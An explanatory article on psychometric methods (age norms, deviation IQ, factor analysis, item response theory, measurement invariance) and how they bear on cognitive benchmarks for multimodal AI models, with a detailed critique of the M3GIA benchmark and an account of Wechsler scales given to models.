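# Cognitive-ability benchmarks for multimodal and multilingual models, and the limits of comparing models with children

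## How ability tests and age norms work for people

Multimodal models are artificial intelligence (AI) models that take in images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some benchmarks draw on the tests psychologists use to measure human abilities, and a few include children's scores for comparison. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *BabyVision* that the best model they tested scored about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds on simple visual puzzles.

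The model may be worse than a six-year-old at seeing and reasoning about pictures, as most readers will conclude, but the scores show this only if the puzzles draw on the same ability in the model as in the children and equal ability leads to equal scores. The children in the study must also resemble six-year-olds in general. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to check conditions like these for people, and comparisons between models and children rely on the tools they developed.

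### How a model takes a test

A multimodal model converts a picture and text into numbers, from which it produces a written reply. To test it, a researcher's program sends it the picture, the question and usually a list of possible answers, then extracts the answer from the reply. In *LEVANTE-bench*, a comparison of models with children aged 5 to 12, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) resized every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and labelled the options with capital letters. They asked most models to return one letter and a reason in a fixed format. They ran every item at least ten times and shuffled the options between runs, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs and may choose an option because of its position in the list. When a question has no options, researchers need a way to judge whether the reply is correct. About two thirds of the BabyVision questions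 have no options, and Chen and colleagues used a second AI model to mark the replies.

Children work through a test's items in order in one sitting, get bored or tired, and may pick up the idea of a task from its early items. A model typically receives each item without the earlier ones, so Tan and colleagues had to adjust the wording of some children's tasks.

### From a construct to a norm

Psychologists cannot observe reasoning ability directly, so they infer it from how people answer questions. They call an ability or trait inferred this way a construct. Test makers first define the construct and the people the test is for. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps, using the example of a personality test for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The makers write items that should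 depend on the construct and give them to a sample of the target population. They then calibrate the test by fitting a statistical model to the answers, which shows how strongly each item tracks the construct. The people who supplied the answers are the calibration sample. The makers rewrite or drop weak items and repeat the process, usually holding back some of the data to avoid keeping items that performed well by chance.

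*Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) explains that two properties of an ability-test item matter most at this stage. The first is its difficulty, which the makers measure by the share of people who get it right. The second is whether those people also tend to get the other items right. An item can fail this second check if it is hard for an irrelevant reason, such as a badly drawn picture. Both properties depend on who took the test. If 70 percent of adults get an item right, the makers would still need new data to know how hard it is for anyone else.

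Calibration alone is also not enough to justify trusting a score. Psychologists define validity as the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score, so the same test can have strong evidence for one interpretation and weak evidence for another. For example, evidence that a mathematics test identifies students who are ready for an advanced course does not show that their scores are a fair way to judge their teachers.

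A raw score, such as 29 items right out of 40, means little unless we know how other people score. A norm, which is the distribution of scores in a defined human sample, provides that comparison. *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* describes the usual procedure. Test makers give the test to a large, representative sample and calculate a percentile for each raw score, which is the share of the sample that scored below it. They then convert the percentiles to a scale that follows the bell-shaped normal curve.

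The same test score can be above average in one comparison group and below average in another. *Normative Data for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) in Mexican Adults* includes an example from a short screening test for cognitive impairment. A raw score of 22 converts to 13 for a 70-year-old and to 7 for a 40-year-old, on a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) of 3. The 70-year-old did better than average for their age, while the 40-year-old may need further clinical assessment.

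Studies of AI models often report a human baseline, which is looser than a norm. It consists of the scores of whichever people the researchers tested for comparison, who might be a handful of graduates or one school's pupils.

### Deviation IQ and age equivalents

The modern IQ is a norm score. It expresses how far a person's result lies from the average for their own age group:

z = (raw score − age-group mean) / age-group standard deviation

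IQ = 100 + 15z

The average is therefore 100 at every age, and one standard deviation is 15 points. Psychologists call this score a deviation IQ because it measures deviation from the age-group average. Suppose a 40-item reasoning test has the following invented averages, with a standard deviation of 4 at each age.

| Age in years | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | 14 | 20 | 24 | 27 | 29 | 30 |

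An eight-year-old who gets 29 items right has z = (29 − 24)/4 = 1.25. The IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.25 = 118.75, or 119 after rounding. If scores follow the normal curve, about 89 percent of eight-year-olds score lower.

The same score of 29 also has an age equivalent, which is the age at which the average child gets that score. In the table, the child's age equivalent is ten years. Some publishers use the mean as the average, and others use the median, which is the score of the middle child.

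Age scores are older than deviation IQs. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces them to the test that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon released in France in 1905 to identify children who needed special help. The test grouped tasks by age, and a child's result was the level the child could reach, later known as mental age. The psychologist Wilhelm Stern then divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. The child in the example would get 10/8 × 100 = 125 by this method, close to the deviation IQ of 119. The ratio stops making sense for adults because mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18. An ordinary 40-year-old with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 40. The Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests, moved to deviation scores, which avoid this problem.

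People still use age equivalents because everyone has some idea of what a ten-year-old is like, but they are poor units of measurement. As Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* explains, skills grow fast in early childhood and more slowly later, so the same change in raw score can mean very different changes in age equivalent. In the table, the average seven-year-old gets six more answers right than the average six-year-old, while one lucky guess can raise a child's age equivalent from ten to eleven. Pearson, which publishes tests, advises against using these scores to diagnose children or decide where to place them.

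An age equivalent also doesn't show how much scores vary within each age. With the invented numbers, roughly one in ten eight-year-olds scores at or above the ten-year-old average, and roughly one in ten ten-year-olds scores at or below the eight-year-old average. An age equivalent of ten is a good result for an eight-year-old, but probably two or three children in every class do that well.

In a passage that Moses quotes, Binet and Simon described their scale as "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", though they would treat it as a measure for practical purposes. The scale ranks children, but it does not establish that the step from six to eight is the same size as the step from ten to twelve.

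Anderson's deeper objection is that children with the same mental age can have different strengths and weaknesses. Studies found this when they compared younger children with high IQs to older children with low IQs, matched on mental age. Anderson explains the difference by arguing that children improve with age mainly because they gain control over their own thinking, whereas children of the same age differ mainly in how fast they process information. That theory is contestable, but the finding does not depend on it, and the finding counts against using an age equivalent to describe how a child thinks. A teacher who knows only that a pupil's age equivalent is ten knows how many items the pupil got right, but not which ones or how the pupil solved them.

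### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

A test maker also has to decide which abilities exist. The most influential answer is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, which arranges human abilities in three layers. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with more than 70 narrow abilities in the bottom layer, such as induction, which is finding a rule from examples. The middle layer has 17 broad abilities, and the top layer is a single general factor, g. The counts vary between versions. *M3GIA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model benchmark built on the theory, lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

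Seven of the broad abilities come up repeatedly in benchmarks for models.

| Broad ability | Symbol | What it covers | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Gf | Solving new problems without a learned method | Choosing the piece that completes a pattern of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Gc | Knowing and using what a person's culture values and teaches | Explaining a word, answering general-knowledge questions |
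| Visual processing | Gv | Comparing, remembering and transforming mental images | Deciding whether one shape is a turned copy of another |
| Quantitative knowledge | Gq | Acquired knowledge of mathematics | Working out a sum |
| Reading and writing | Grw | Skill with written language | Answering questions about a passage |
| Working memory | Gwm | Holding information briefly while working on it | Repeating a string of digits backwards |
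| Processing speed | Gs | Doing simple tasks quickly and accurately | Matching symbols to digits against the clock |

Most test items draw on more than one of these abilities. Someone who continues the series 2, 5, 11, 23 has to find the rule (double the number and add one), which takes fluid reasoning, and also has to do the arithmetic. People who label a set of items "fluid reasoning" are therefore claiming that scores on those items differ mostly because of differences in fluid reasoning.

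CHC theory is a classification that groups tests whose scores correlate across people. Niileksela and colleagues say that it does not explain why the mathematics skills they study develop. Among its founders, Horn rejected the general factor, while Carroll thought the evidence for it was overwhelming. For reasons like this, McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recommends speaking of a family of related CHC theories.

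### The general factor and the factor model

The general factor starts from a simple regularity. People who do better than average on one ability test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman noticed this in children's school marks in 1904. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold, and they use factor analysis to summarise it. The basic equation is

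X = a + λξ + e

Here X is a person's score on a test or item, and ξ (xi) is the person's unobserved level on the construct. The intercept a is the expected score when ξ is zero. The factor loading λ (lambda) measures how strongly the score depends on the construct, and equals the covariance of X and ξ divided by the variance of ξ. The last term, e, is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If a memory test has a = 10 and λ = 3, and ξ is measured in standard deviations from the average, a person at ξ = 1 should score about 13 and a person at ξ = −1 about 7.

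Loadings can be estimated without observing ξ because they affect the correlations between tests. If every score and the factor have a standard deviation of 1, and the tests share nothing except the factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Factor analysis works in reverse, finding the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. In a large set of human ability tests, it finds clusters of tests that correspond to the broad abilities. These clusters also correlate with each other, and g is the factor that accounts for those correlations.

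The general factor, g, summarises differences between people. It is derived from correlations between test scores across a sample, so it can't be found by testing one person. If everyone in a sample had the same vocabulary, a vocabulary test would not correlate with any other test and would have no loading on g, even if everyone used their vocabulary constantly. A high average score is not evidence for g either, because adding ten points to everyone's score on every test would leave the correlations unchanged.

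Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different ability tests correlate positively. Anderson reports a consensus among specialists that g, the general factor, is a real phenomenon of human intelligence, but complains that factor analyses of test scores only describe the data they use. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes theories that do not assume a single underlying ability. In process overlap theory, tests correlate because they require some of the same mental processes. In dynamic mutualism, abilities help each other grow during development. Either could produce positive correlations between all the tests in a battery, so a strong general factor does not establish that the correlations have a single cause.

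### The Rasch model

The factor equation suits scores that can take many values. For single items that a person gets either right or wrong, test makers generally turn to item response theory (IRT), a family of models that estimate each person's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of answers. The simplest comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

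P is the probability of a right answer, θ (theta) is the person's ability, δ (delta) is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and P depends only on the difference between them. A person with θ = 1 facing an item with δ = 0 has P = 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. For the same person, P is 0.5 on an item with δ = 1 and about 0.27 on an item with δ = 2.

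A person who knows nothing can still guess the right answer to a multiple-choice item, so the model needs an adjustment. With four options, the probability of a correct answer has a floor of 0.25, and the model applies to the remaining 0.75. A probability of 0.73 then becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 0.80. Tan and colleagues report such floors in the models that score the children's answers.

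IRT can compare people who have taken different items. The tasks that Tan and colleagues use are adaptive, which means the software chooses items to suit each child, so that young children do not face a run of questions they cannot answer and older ones do not get bored. The share of right answers is useless for comparing these children, because one may get six out of ten on easy items and another six out of ten on hard ones. Once the difficulty of each item is known, the IRT model can place both children on the same ability scale.

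That convenience depends on a strong assumption. If one child's θ is one unit higher than another's, the first child's odds of answering correctly must be about 2.7 times the second's on every item in the test. If the second child does better on some type of item, and not just by luck, a single number no longer captures the difference between them. Test makers can relax part of the model. For mental rotation, LEVANTE uses a version that also lets items differ in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker children. But even the relaxed model requires some pattern to hold across items, and only calibration data can show whether it does.

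### Measurement invariance

All of this concerns one population. Comparing two groups on a test requires a further condition, measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues state in the form that the statistician William Meredith gave it in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, y is a level of the construct, and g is a group (not the general factor). The equation has to hold for every level and every group, which means that people with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

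Suppose the memory test has a = 10 and λ = 3 in one group, but in a second group λ is the same and a is 8, perhaps because the words to be remembered are less familiar there. Two people with identical memories, both at ξ = 1, will score about 13 and 11, and a tester who compares the raw scores will conclude that the second has the worse memory. A difference in λ is a more serious problem, because the same gap between scores then stands for different gaps in ability. If λ is 3 in one group and 1 in the other, a one-unit improvement in memory raises the score by three points in the first group and one in the second. If λ is near zero in the second group, the test is measuring something other than memory there.

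Researchers check for this with confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the factor equation to both groups and test whether the intercept a and the loading λ are the same in each. If only the loadings match, the test meets a weaker condition called metric invariance, which means that a given rise in ability adds the same number of points in each group. Comparing the groups' averages requires equal intercepts as well.

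Groups can score differently on an invariant test, as ten-year-olds and eight-year-olds should on a test of reasoning, where the older children should do better. Equal averages don't establish invariance, because a lower intercept can hide a group's higher ability. The BabyVision comparison requires invariance between children and models, and Sühr and colleagues argue against giving human tests to AI largely because evidence for this kind of invariance is lacking.

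Translation raises the same problem among people. A picture-vocabulary item that asks for the raccoon is easy for many children in Canada, but the Spanish version could be much harder for children who have never seen one. If the item's difficulty is δ = 0 in English and δ = 1 in Spanish, a child with ability θ = 1 has a 73 percent chance of getting it right in English and a 50 percent chance in Spanish. A tester who uses the English difficulties for the Spanish version will wrongly attribute the extra mistakes to lower ability.

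Accurate translation does not solve this problem, because an item's difficulty depends partly on how often children encounter the word or object. Test makers have to recalibrate the test by giving the translated items to a sample of children who speak the language and estimating the difficulties again. Items that are equally hard in both languages can then link the two scales. The test also needs new norms, because the existing ones describe the children who took the original. For most LEVANTE tasks, Tan and colleagues use IRT models that handle several groups of children at once. For M3GIA, Song and colleagues instead drew culture-bound questions from native sources in each language and reused only material such as abstract pattern puzzles and number series. This makes the content fairer, but speakers of different languages then answer partly different questions, so their percentages of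 correct answers are not comparable until someone links the question sets.

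## M3GIA: a test of five abilities in six languages

Song and colleagues published M3GIA in June 2024 and describe it as the first benchmark to test multimodal models on the basis of CHC theory. The top-scoring models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were only months old at the time. Both companies have replaced them several times since, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still worth studying. Song's team sorted questions by the human ability they should draw on, fitted a factor model to people's answers, and used it to give each AI model a single score for general intelligence in each of six languages.

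### How the test is built

M3GIA covers five of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, visual processing, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Song and colleagues left out hearing because most models could not yet process sound. They left out memory and processing speed because, in an AI system, both depend heavily on technology outside the model, such as a searchable database. These omissions are reasonable, but they change what a general score summarises. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, an intelligence test for people, also has five factors. Four match M3GIA's, but the fifth is working memory rather than reading and writing.

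The test has 300 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Korean). Of the 1,800 questions, 1,200 come with an image. Each language has the same 18 types of question in the same numbers.

| Ability | Question types, with the number of questions per language |
|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | General information (20), vocabulary (15), logos (15) |
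| Visual processing | Rotating and assembling shapes (30), finding matching pictures (15), judging where objects are in a photograph (15) |
| Reading and writing | Text passages (15), passages with pictures as answers (10), comics (15) |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical facts (25), algebra (15), geometry (10), everyday sums (10) |
| Fluid reasoning | Number series (20), odd one out (20), pattern matrices (10), syllogisms (20), everyday reasoning (20) |

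In one number-series question, the test-taker must find the number that follows 22, 21, 23, 22, 24, 23. The numbers alternately fall by one and rise by two, so the answer is 25. In a syllogism question, the premises are that all good athletes win and that all good athletes eat well. The test-taker must decide whether it follows that everyone who eats well is a good athlete, and whether it follows that everyone who wins eats well. Neither follows, because people who are not good athletes may also win or eat well. GPT-4o wrongly accepted the second conclusion.

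The researchers translated abstract puzzles like the number series and took the culture-bound questions from websites and school exam papers in each language. One English question shows a hundred-dollar note and asks which city has the building pictured on it (Philadelphia). A Chinese question shows the logo of Hangzhou, a stylised Chinese character, and asks which character it is. GPT-4o got this right, while GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, chose the character that stands for Shanghai.

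Many questions count towards more than one ability. A logo question counts towards comprehension-knowledge and visual processing, and a geometry question counts towards visual processing, quantitative knowledge and fluid reasoning. By Song and colleagues' labels, 110 of the 300 questions in each language count towards visual processing, and 50 of those also count towards another ability. Some of the correlation between ability scores therefore comes from shared questions.

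Ten volunteers per language tried the questions before the main study. The researchers reworded 28 questions and corrected six answers based on their comments. To check that the images mattered, the researchers also tested GPT-4V without them. Its accuracy on the visual-spatial questions fell from 48.0 to 23.9 percent, about the same as guessing among four options.

### What people and models scored

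For a human baseline, Song and colleagues paid 480 people, 80 for each language, to answer the 300 questions online in their native language. Participants earned more for more right answers. The questionnaire included simple instructions such as "Please select option B", and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who failed more than two of them. They report no ages or levels of schooling, so the results can't serve as a norm. The models had some advantages because the researchers chose the prompt that worked best for each model on a separate set of questions and averaged its results over five runs.

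The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all six languages.

| Ability | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 69.7 | 54.3 | 50.1 |
| Comprehension-knowledge | 79.1 | 75.8 | 72.3 |
| Visual processing | 81.1 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 65.4 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Reading and writing | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
| All questions | 76.9 | 62.4 | 59.8 |

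Both models read about as well as the participants, but both were far behind in visual processing, Gemini by 27 percentage points and GPT-4o by 35. In fluid reasoning, GPT-4o almost matched people in deduction (59.2 percent against 60.0) but trailed them in induction (58.0 against 86.8). Among the induction questions, it did well on number series but very badly on pattern matrices. In one matrix that Song and colleagues examined, it misread the position of a black square and so chose the wrong answer. They concluded that the model could reason effectively but sometimes made small mistakes in recognising shapes.

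If they are right, the matrices measured different things in people and in GPT-4o. Few adults have trouble seeing where a black square is, so differences between people's matrix scores come mostly from reasoning. GPT-4o could get a matrix wrong because it misread the image and had no correct information to reason from. Its low score for fluid reasoning may therefore be partly a second measure of its weak vision.

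### How the general score works

Song and colleagues calculated the general score from accuracy on the 18 question types. Because the questions differ between languages, they fitted a separate confirmatory factor model for each language, using 60 of its 80 participants. They expressed each person's accuracy on every question type as a distance from the average in standard deviations. In the factor model, which is based on CHC theory, each question type depends on one of the five abilities, and each ability depends on a general factor. They used the fitted model to calculate general scores for the other 20 participants, found that these scores correlated with total accuracy, and then applied it to the AI models.

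Anyone can score another AI model with the code that Song and colleagues released. The user enters into a spreadsheet the number of right answers for each of the 18 question types, then runs the program for the language tested.

Sixty people are very few for this factor model, which has about 40 quantities to estimate, including the loadings. The estimates also depend on uncertain correlations. If two question types correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, a sample of 60 could easily show anything from 0.28 to 0.67.

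The standards for accepting the factor model were also loose. The comparative fit index measures how much better a factor model reproduces the data than a model in which no scores correlate, and its best value is 1. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.90, and many prefer 0.95, but Song's team accepted values above "0.8 or 0.9". They used the conventional limit of 0.08 for a second index, which reflects the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations. They report these thresholds but not the values their six factor models reached, so readers can't tell how well any of the models fits.

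It is also unclear who supplied the data. The main text describes 80 participants in each of six languages, but the appendix on scoring describes 80 participants across four languages (Chinese, English, Portuguese and Korean). The appendix passage also calls the benchmark MarcoBench, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. It omits Spanish and French, and GPT-4o's general score fell furthest below the human mean in French.

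The next table shows the general scores. The last two columns set the human mean in each language to 100.

| Language | Human mean | GPT-4o | GPT-4o (human mean = 100) | GPT-4V (human mean = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.01 | 13.85 | 86.5 | 78.8 |
| Spanish | 16.22 | 13.12 | 80.9 | 86.5 |
| Portuguese | 16.00 | 12.80 | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| Korean | 18.05 | 13.01 | 72.1 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | 16.69 | 11.46 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
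| French | 19.52 | 12.37 | 63.3 | 70.8 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the best models had reached the lower end of the human range in English but remained well behind people in the other five languages. However, in their own table, GPT-4V has the same score in Spanish as GPT-4o has in English.

### Why the general score tracks total accuracy

The AI models' general scores correlated with their total accuracy at above 0.93, even though the weights in the general score come from human data. (A figure caption gives 0.93 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation at least 0.96.) Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' cognitive structure resembles that of people. They draw a similar conclusion because the same few models led on most abilities.

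The trouble is that both numbers are sums of the same 18 results. Apart from constants, which do not affect a correlation, they are

Total accuracy: T = n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … + n₁₈x₁₈

General score: G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈

Here x₁ is a model's accuracy on the first question type, n₁ is that type's share of the questions, and w₁ is its weight from the human factor model. If models that do well on one type tend to do well on the others, G will rise and fall with T for almost any set of positive weights.

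An invented example shows how little the weights matter. Suppose the 18 types have equal numbers of questions and equal spread, and every pair of types correlates at 0.5 across models. Suppose also that the human weights are replaced with weights that ignore nine of the types and count the other nine equally. With each type's variance set to 1, the variance of G is 45, the variance of T is 171 and their covariance is 85.5. The correlation is 85.5/√(45 × 171), or about 0.97, so a score that ignores half the test and uses no human data would pass the check.

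To find out whether models share the human factor structure, researchers would have to fit the factor model to the AI results as well and compare the loadings and intercepts with those for people. Sühr and colleagues require this test, called measurement invariance, before anyone interprets a model's score as they would a person's. M3GIA's two dozen models are far too few for it, and several are closely related.

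The accuracy figures already give some reason to expect a failure. GPT-4o was slightly above the human average in reading and 35 points below it in visual processing. People can have uneven abilities too, but the more of the variation in their scores the general factor explains, the rarer a gap like this should be.

### Why 86.5 is not an IQ

GPT-4o's English score of 86.5 looks like an IQ because the human mean is 100 on both scales. Song and colleagues do not call it one, and they calculated it differently. They divided the model's general score by the human mean:

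100 × 13.85 / 16.01 = 86.5

A deviation IQ depends on the standard deviation of people's scores, which the paper does not give. If it were 2 among the English-speaking participants, GPT-4o would be 1.08 standard deviations below their mean, which corresponds to an IQ of 84. If it were 4, the IQ would be 92.

The claim that the best models had reached the lower end of the human range allows a rough guess at GPT-4o's IQ. The paper calls this range a "confidence interval", which strictly means a range of plausible values for the mean. With 80 participants, a 95 percent interval for the mean extends only 0.22 standard deviations below it. GPT-4o's score could fall inside such an interval only if the standard deviation were about 10, which is implausible for a scale with a mean of 16. The researchers more likely meant the range that contains most individual participants. If that was the middle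 95 percent, GPT-4o scored about two standard deviations below average, which corresponds to an IQ close to 70, lower than all but two or three people in a hundred.

Dividing by the mean causes a second problem, because a ratio makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured, as it does for length. A factor score of zero does not mean this, and researchers can put the zero wherever they like. Adding 10 to every general score, for people and models alike, would leave the distances between them unchanged but raise GPT-4o's 86.5 to 91.7.

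The low end of M3GIA's scale has the same problem. LLaVA-1.6-7b, a small open model, answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Its English score was still 42.1, which could be misread as two fifths of average human intelligence.

### Comparing one language with another

GPT-4o's general score was higher in French (12.37) than in Chinese (11.46), but the order reverses when the human mean in each language is set to 100, because the French participants had the highest mean of any group. They may have been more able or better educated than the Chinese participants, the French questions may have been easier for people, or the French factor model may produce larger numbers. The published results can't separate these explanations.

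Setting every human mean to 100 assumes that the six groups were equally able on average, but samples of 80 paid volunteers do little to ensure that. Tan and colleagues do not compare children's ability between countries, because their research sites recruited and tested the children differently.

The choice of language also affects the evidence for one of M3GIA's bolder claims. Song and colleagues trained five models whose language models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). General scores hardly changed between 7 and 14 billion parameters and then rose, which they interpret as a possible threshold for general intelligence somewhere between 13 and 32 billion. The normalised English score rose from 52.8 to 66.1 between 14 and 32 billion. Over the same range, the French score rose only from 46.9 to 49.3, a smaller gain than the one between 1.8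 and 7 billion. A threshold in general ability should be visible in both languages.

M3GIA's translated puzzles could link the six languages, but only if they are equally hard in each. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether translated questions keep their difficulty for AI models. They tested about 100 fairly small language models on two text benchmarks, MGSM (school arithmetic problems, in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (exam-style questions on many subjects, in seven languages). They fitted the Rasch model separately in each language, then lined up the scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable. This step removes any general disadvantage of working in, say, Swahili.

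Even after this correction, 48 percent of the arithmetic questions and 32 percent of the exam questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. On average, a model with a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly in one language had a chance about 22 percentage points higher or lower in the other. M3GIA's number series contain far fewer words than these problems, so their difficulty might vary less between languages, but someone would have to check each one.

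Dhar and colleagues also looked at discrimination, which is how sharply a question separates stronger takers from weaker ones. Discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that all languages rank the arithmetic questions identically, agreement was 0.19 for discrimination and 0.54 for difficulty. Discrimination has the same role in IRT as the loading in factor analysis, and M3GIA's weights depend on loadings. M3GIA's loadings describe people, so the finding does not transfer directly, but it suggests that fitting a separate factor model for each language was the right decision. The drawback is that each of the six general scores weights the abilities differently, so the scores do not share a unit.

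### Native questions and translated ones

Translating everything would have given all six languages the same questions, but it would have tested a lot of knowledge about the English-speaking world. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, includes both locally written questions and questions translated from English. Using one set instead of the other changed the average score in a language by up to 15 percentage points and changed which languages appeared hardest for the models.

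How much this matters depends on the subject. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared machine-translated versions of MMLU, the English benchmark behind Global MMLU, with native question sets in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They tested whether 29 models' translated scores helped predict their native scores after accounting for each model's size and command of the language. The translated scores helped most with a set of Swedish university-entrance and professional exams, and did not detectably help with questions about Swedish people and events. Those were the only questions without answer options, so the format may explain part of the difference.

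These findings support M3GIA's division between translated puzzles and native general-knowledge questions. Researchers would still have to link the native questions across languages, and human scores can help only if the participants in each language group, such as Korean and French, are equally able.

Some researchers who compare countries, including the political scientist Christian Welzel, reject strict measurement invariance as a requirement. The index of values he created, which *GYROval* (2026) uses to test language models, does not meet it even for people, because only one of its components works equivalently across countries. A weaker standard might be enough for some purposes, but M3GIA would still need evidence that it meets one. Song and colleagues report no invariance test of any kind between languages or between people and models.

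### Language effects in newer models

The large gaps between languages in M3GIA may be partly due to its use of models from 2024. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested newer models on 25 reading and mathematics questions from PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds whose organisers carefully translate and check each question. At its highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 percent in English and Portuguese, 99 in French, 98 in Spanish, 97 in Chinese and 92 in Korean. Each question is worth four points, so the gap between English and Korean is equivalent to two questions. But scores this close to the maximum could hide real differences in ability, and the test has no images.

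Some current models still have large gaps between languages when questions involve images. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) tests models with matched questions about information-rich images in several languages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model Kimi K3 both averaged about 80 percent when the questions and images were in the same language. The gap between the best and worst language was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi.

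When the questions stayed in English and only the text inside the images changed language, all 25 models did worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost 4.2 points, and one version of Qwen3.5 lost 13.0. M3GIA's comics and logos also contain text in the local language. A model could score low on the Korean versions because it has trouble reading the text in the picture, even if it understands the story.

Language also affects how models answer psychological questionnaires, which have no right answers. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave 21 questionnaires to six models in eight languages. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 percent of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Two researchers checked only a sample of the machine translations, so changes in wording may account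 for some of the differences.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English. Switching language raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, so adjusting every score by the same amount would not correct for the effect. It also changed how often models answered. Kimi K2 gave no usable answer to 34 percent of the questions in English and 6 percent in Chinese.

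A classifier trained on the English answers could still identify which model had produced a set of Chinese answers up to 78 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Questionnaires do not measure ability, so we can't use these results to predict how M3GIA's scores would change. But they suggest that researchers should check each question for language effects before correcting a total score.

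The M3GIA project page has instructions for scoring a new model, but Song and colleagues have not added results for later models to it. New results would also raise the problem of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. The questions have been on a public website since 2024, and the researchers originally gathered the answers to 1,170 of them from the internet.

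## The Wechsler intelligence scales given to models, and KidGym, a benchmark modelled on them

M3GIA's questions were new, so Song and colleagues had to recruit people to find out what an ordinary score was. Other researchers have started from the Wechsler scales, which already have norms. There are separate scales for adults, preschool children and older children. EBSCO's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC)* explains that the scale for older children dates from 1949 and covers ages 6 to 16. One team gave models the adult scale almost unchanged, and another built a set of computer games around the abilities that the preschool scale measures.

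### The adult scale, almost unchanged

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, tested ten models on parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. They turned the manual's instructions and items into prompts and gave the picture items to the six multimodal models. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers. The team compared each score with the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

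The scale groups short tests, called subtests, into four indexes. For verbal comprehension, people define words, explain what two things have in common and answer general-knowledge questions. For working memory, they repeat and reorder strings of digits and letters and do mental arithmetic. For perceptual reasoning, they solve visual puzzles, such as completing a pattern or choosing the shapes that balance a pictured weighing scale. For processing speed, they do simple timed tasks.

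Galatzer-Levy's team left out the processing speed subtests because they saw no way to reproduce the conditions under which people take them. Without a processing speed index, they could not calculate a full-scale IQ. They also substituted the balancing puzzles for Block Design, in which people copy patterns with real cubes. The scale's rules allow this substitution.

The table shows the index scores of three models, with percentiles in brackets. Each index is scaled like a deviation IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

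| Index | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 114 (82) |
| Working memory | 150 (above 99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 139 (99.5) |
| Perceptual reasoning | 58 (0.3) | 81 (10) | 50 (below 0.1) |

Like M3GIA's scores, these 2024 figures are out of date, but they show what happens when a model's test results are scored against a human norm.

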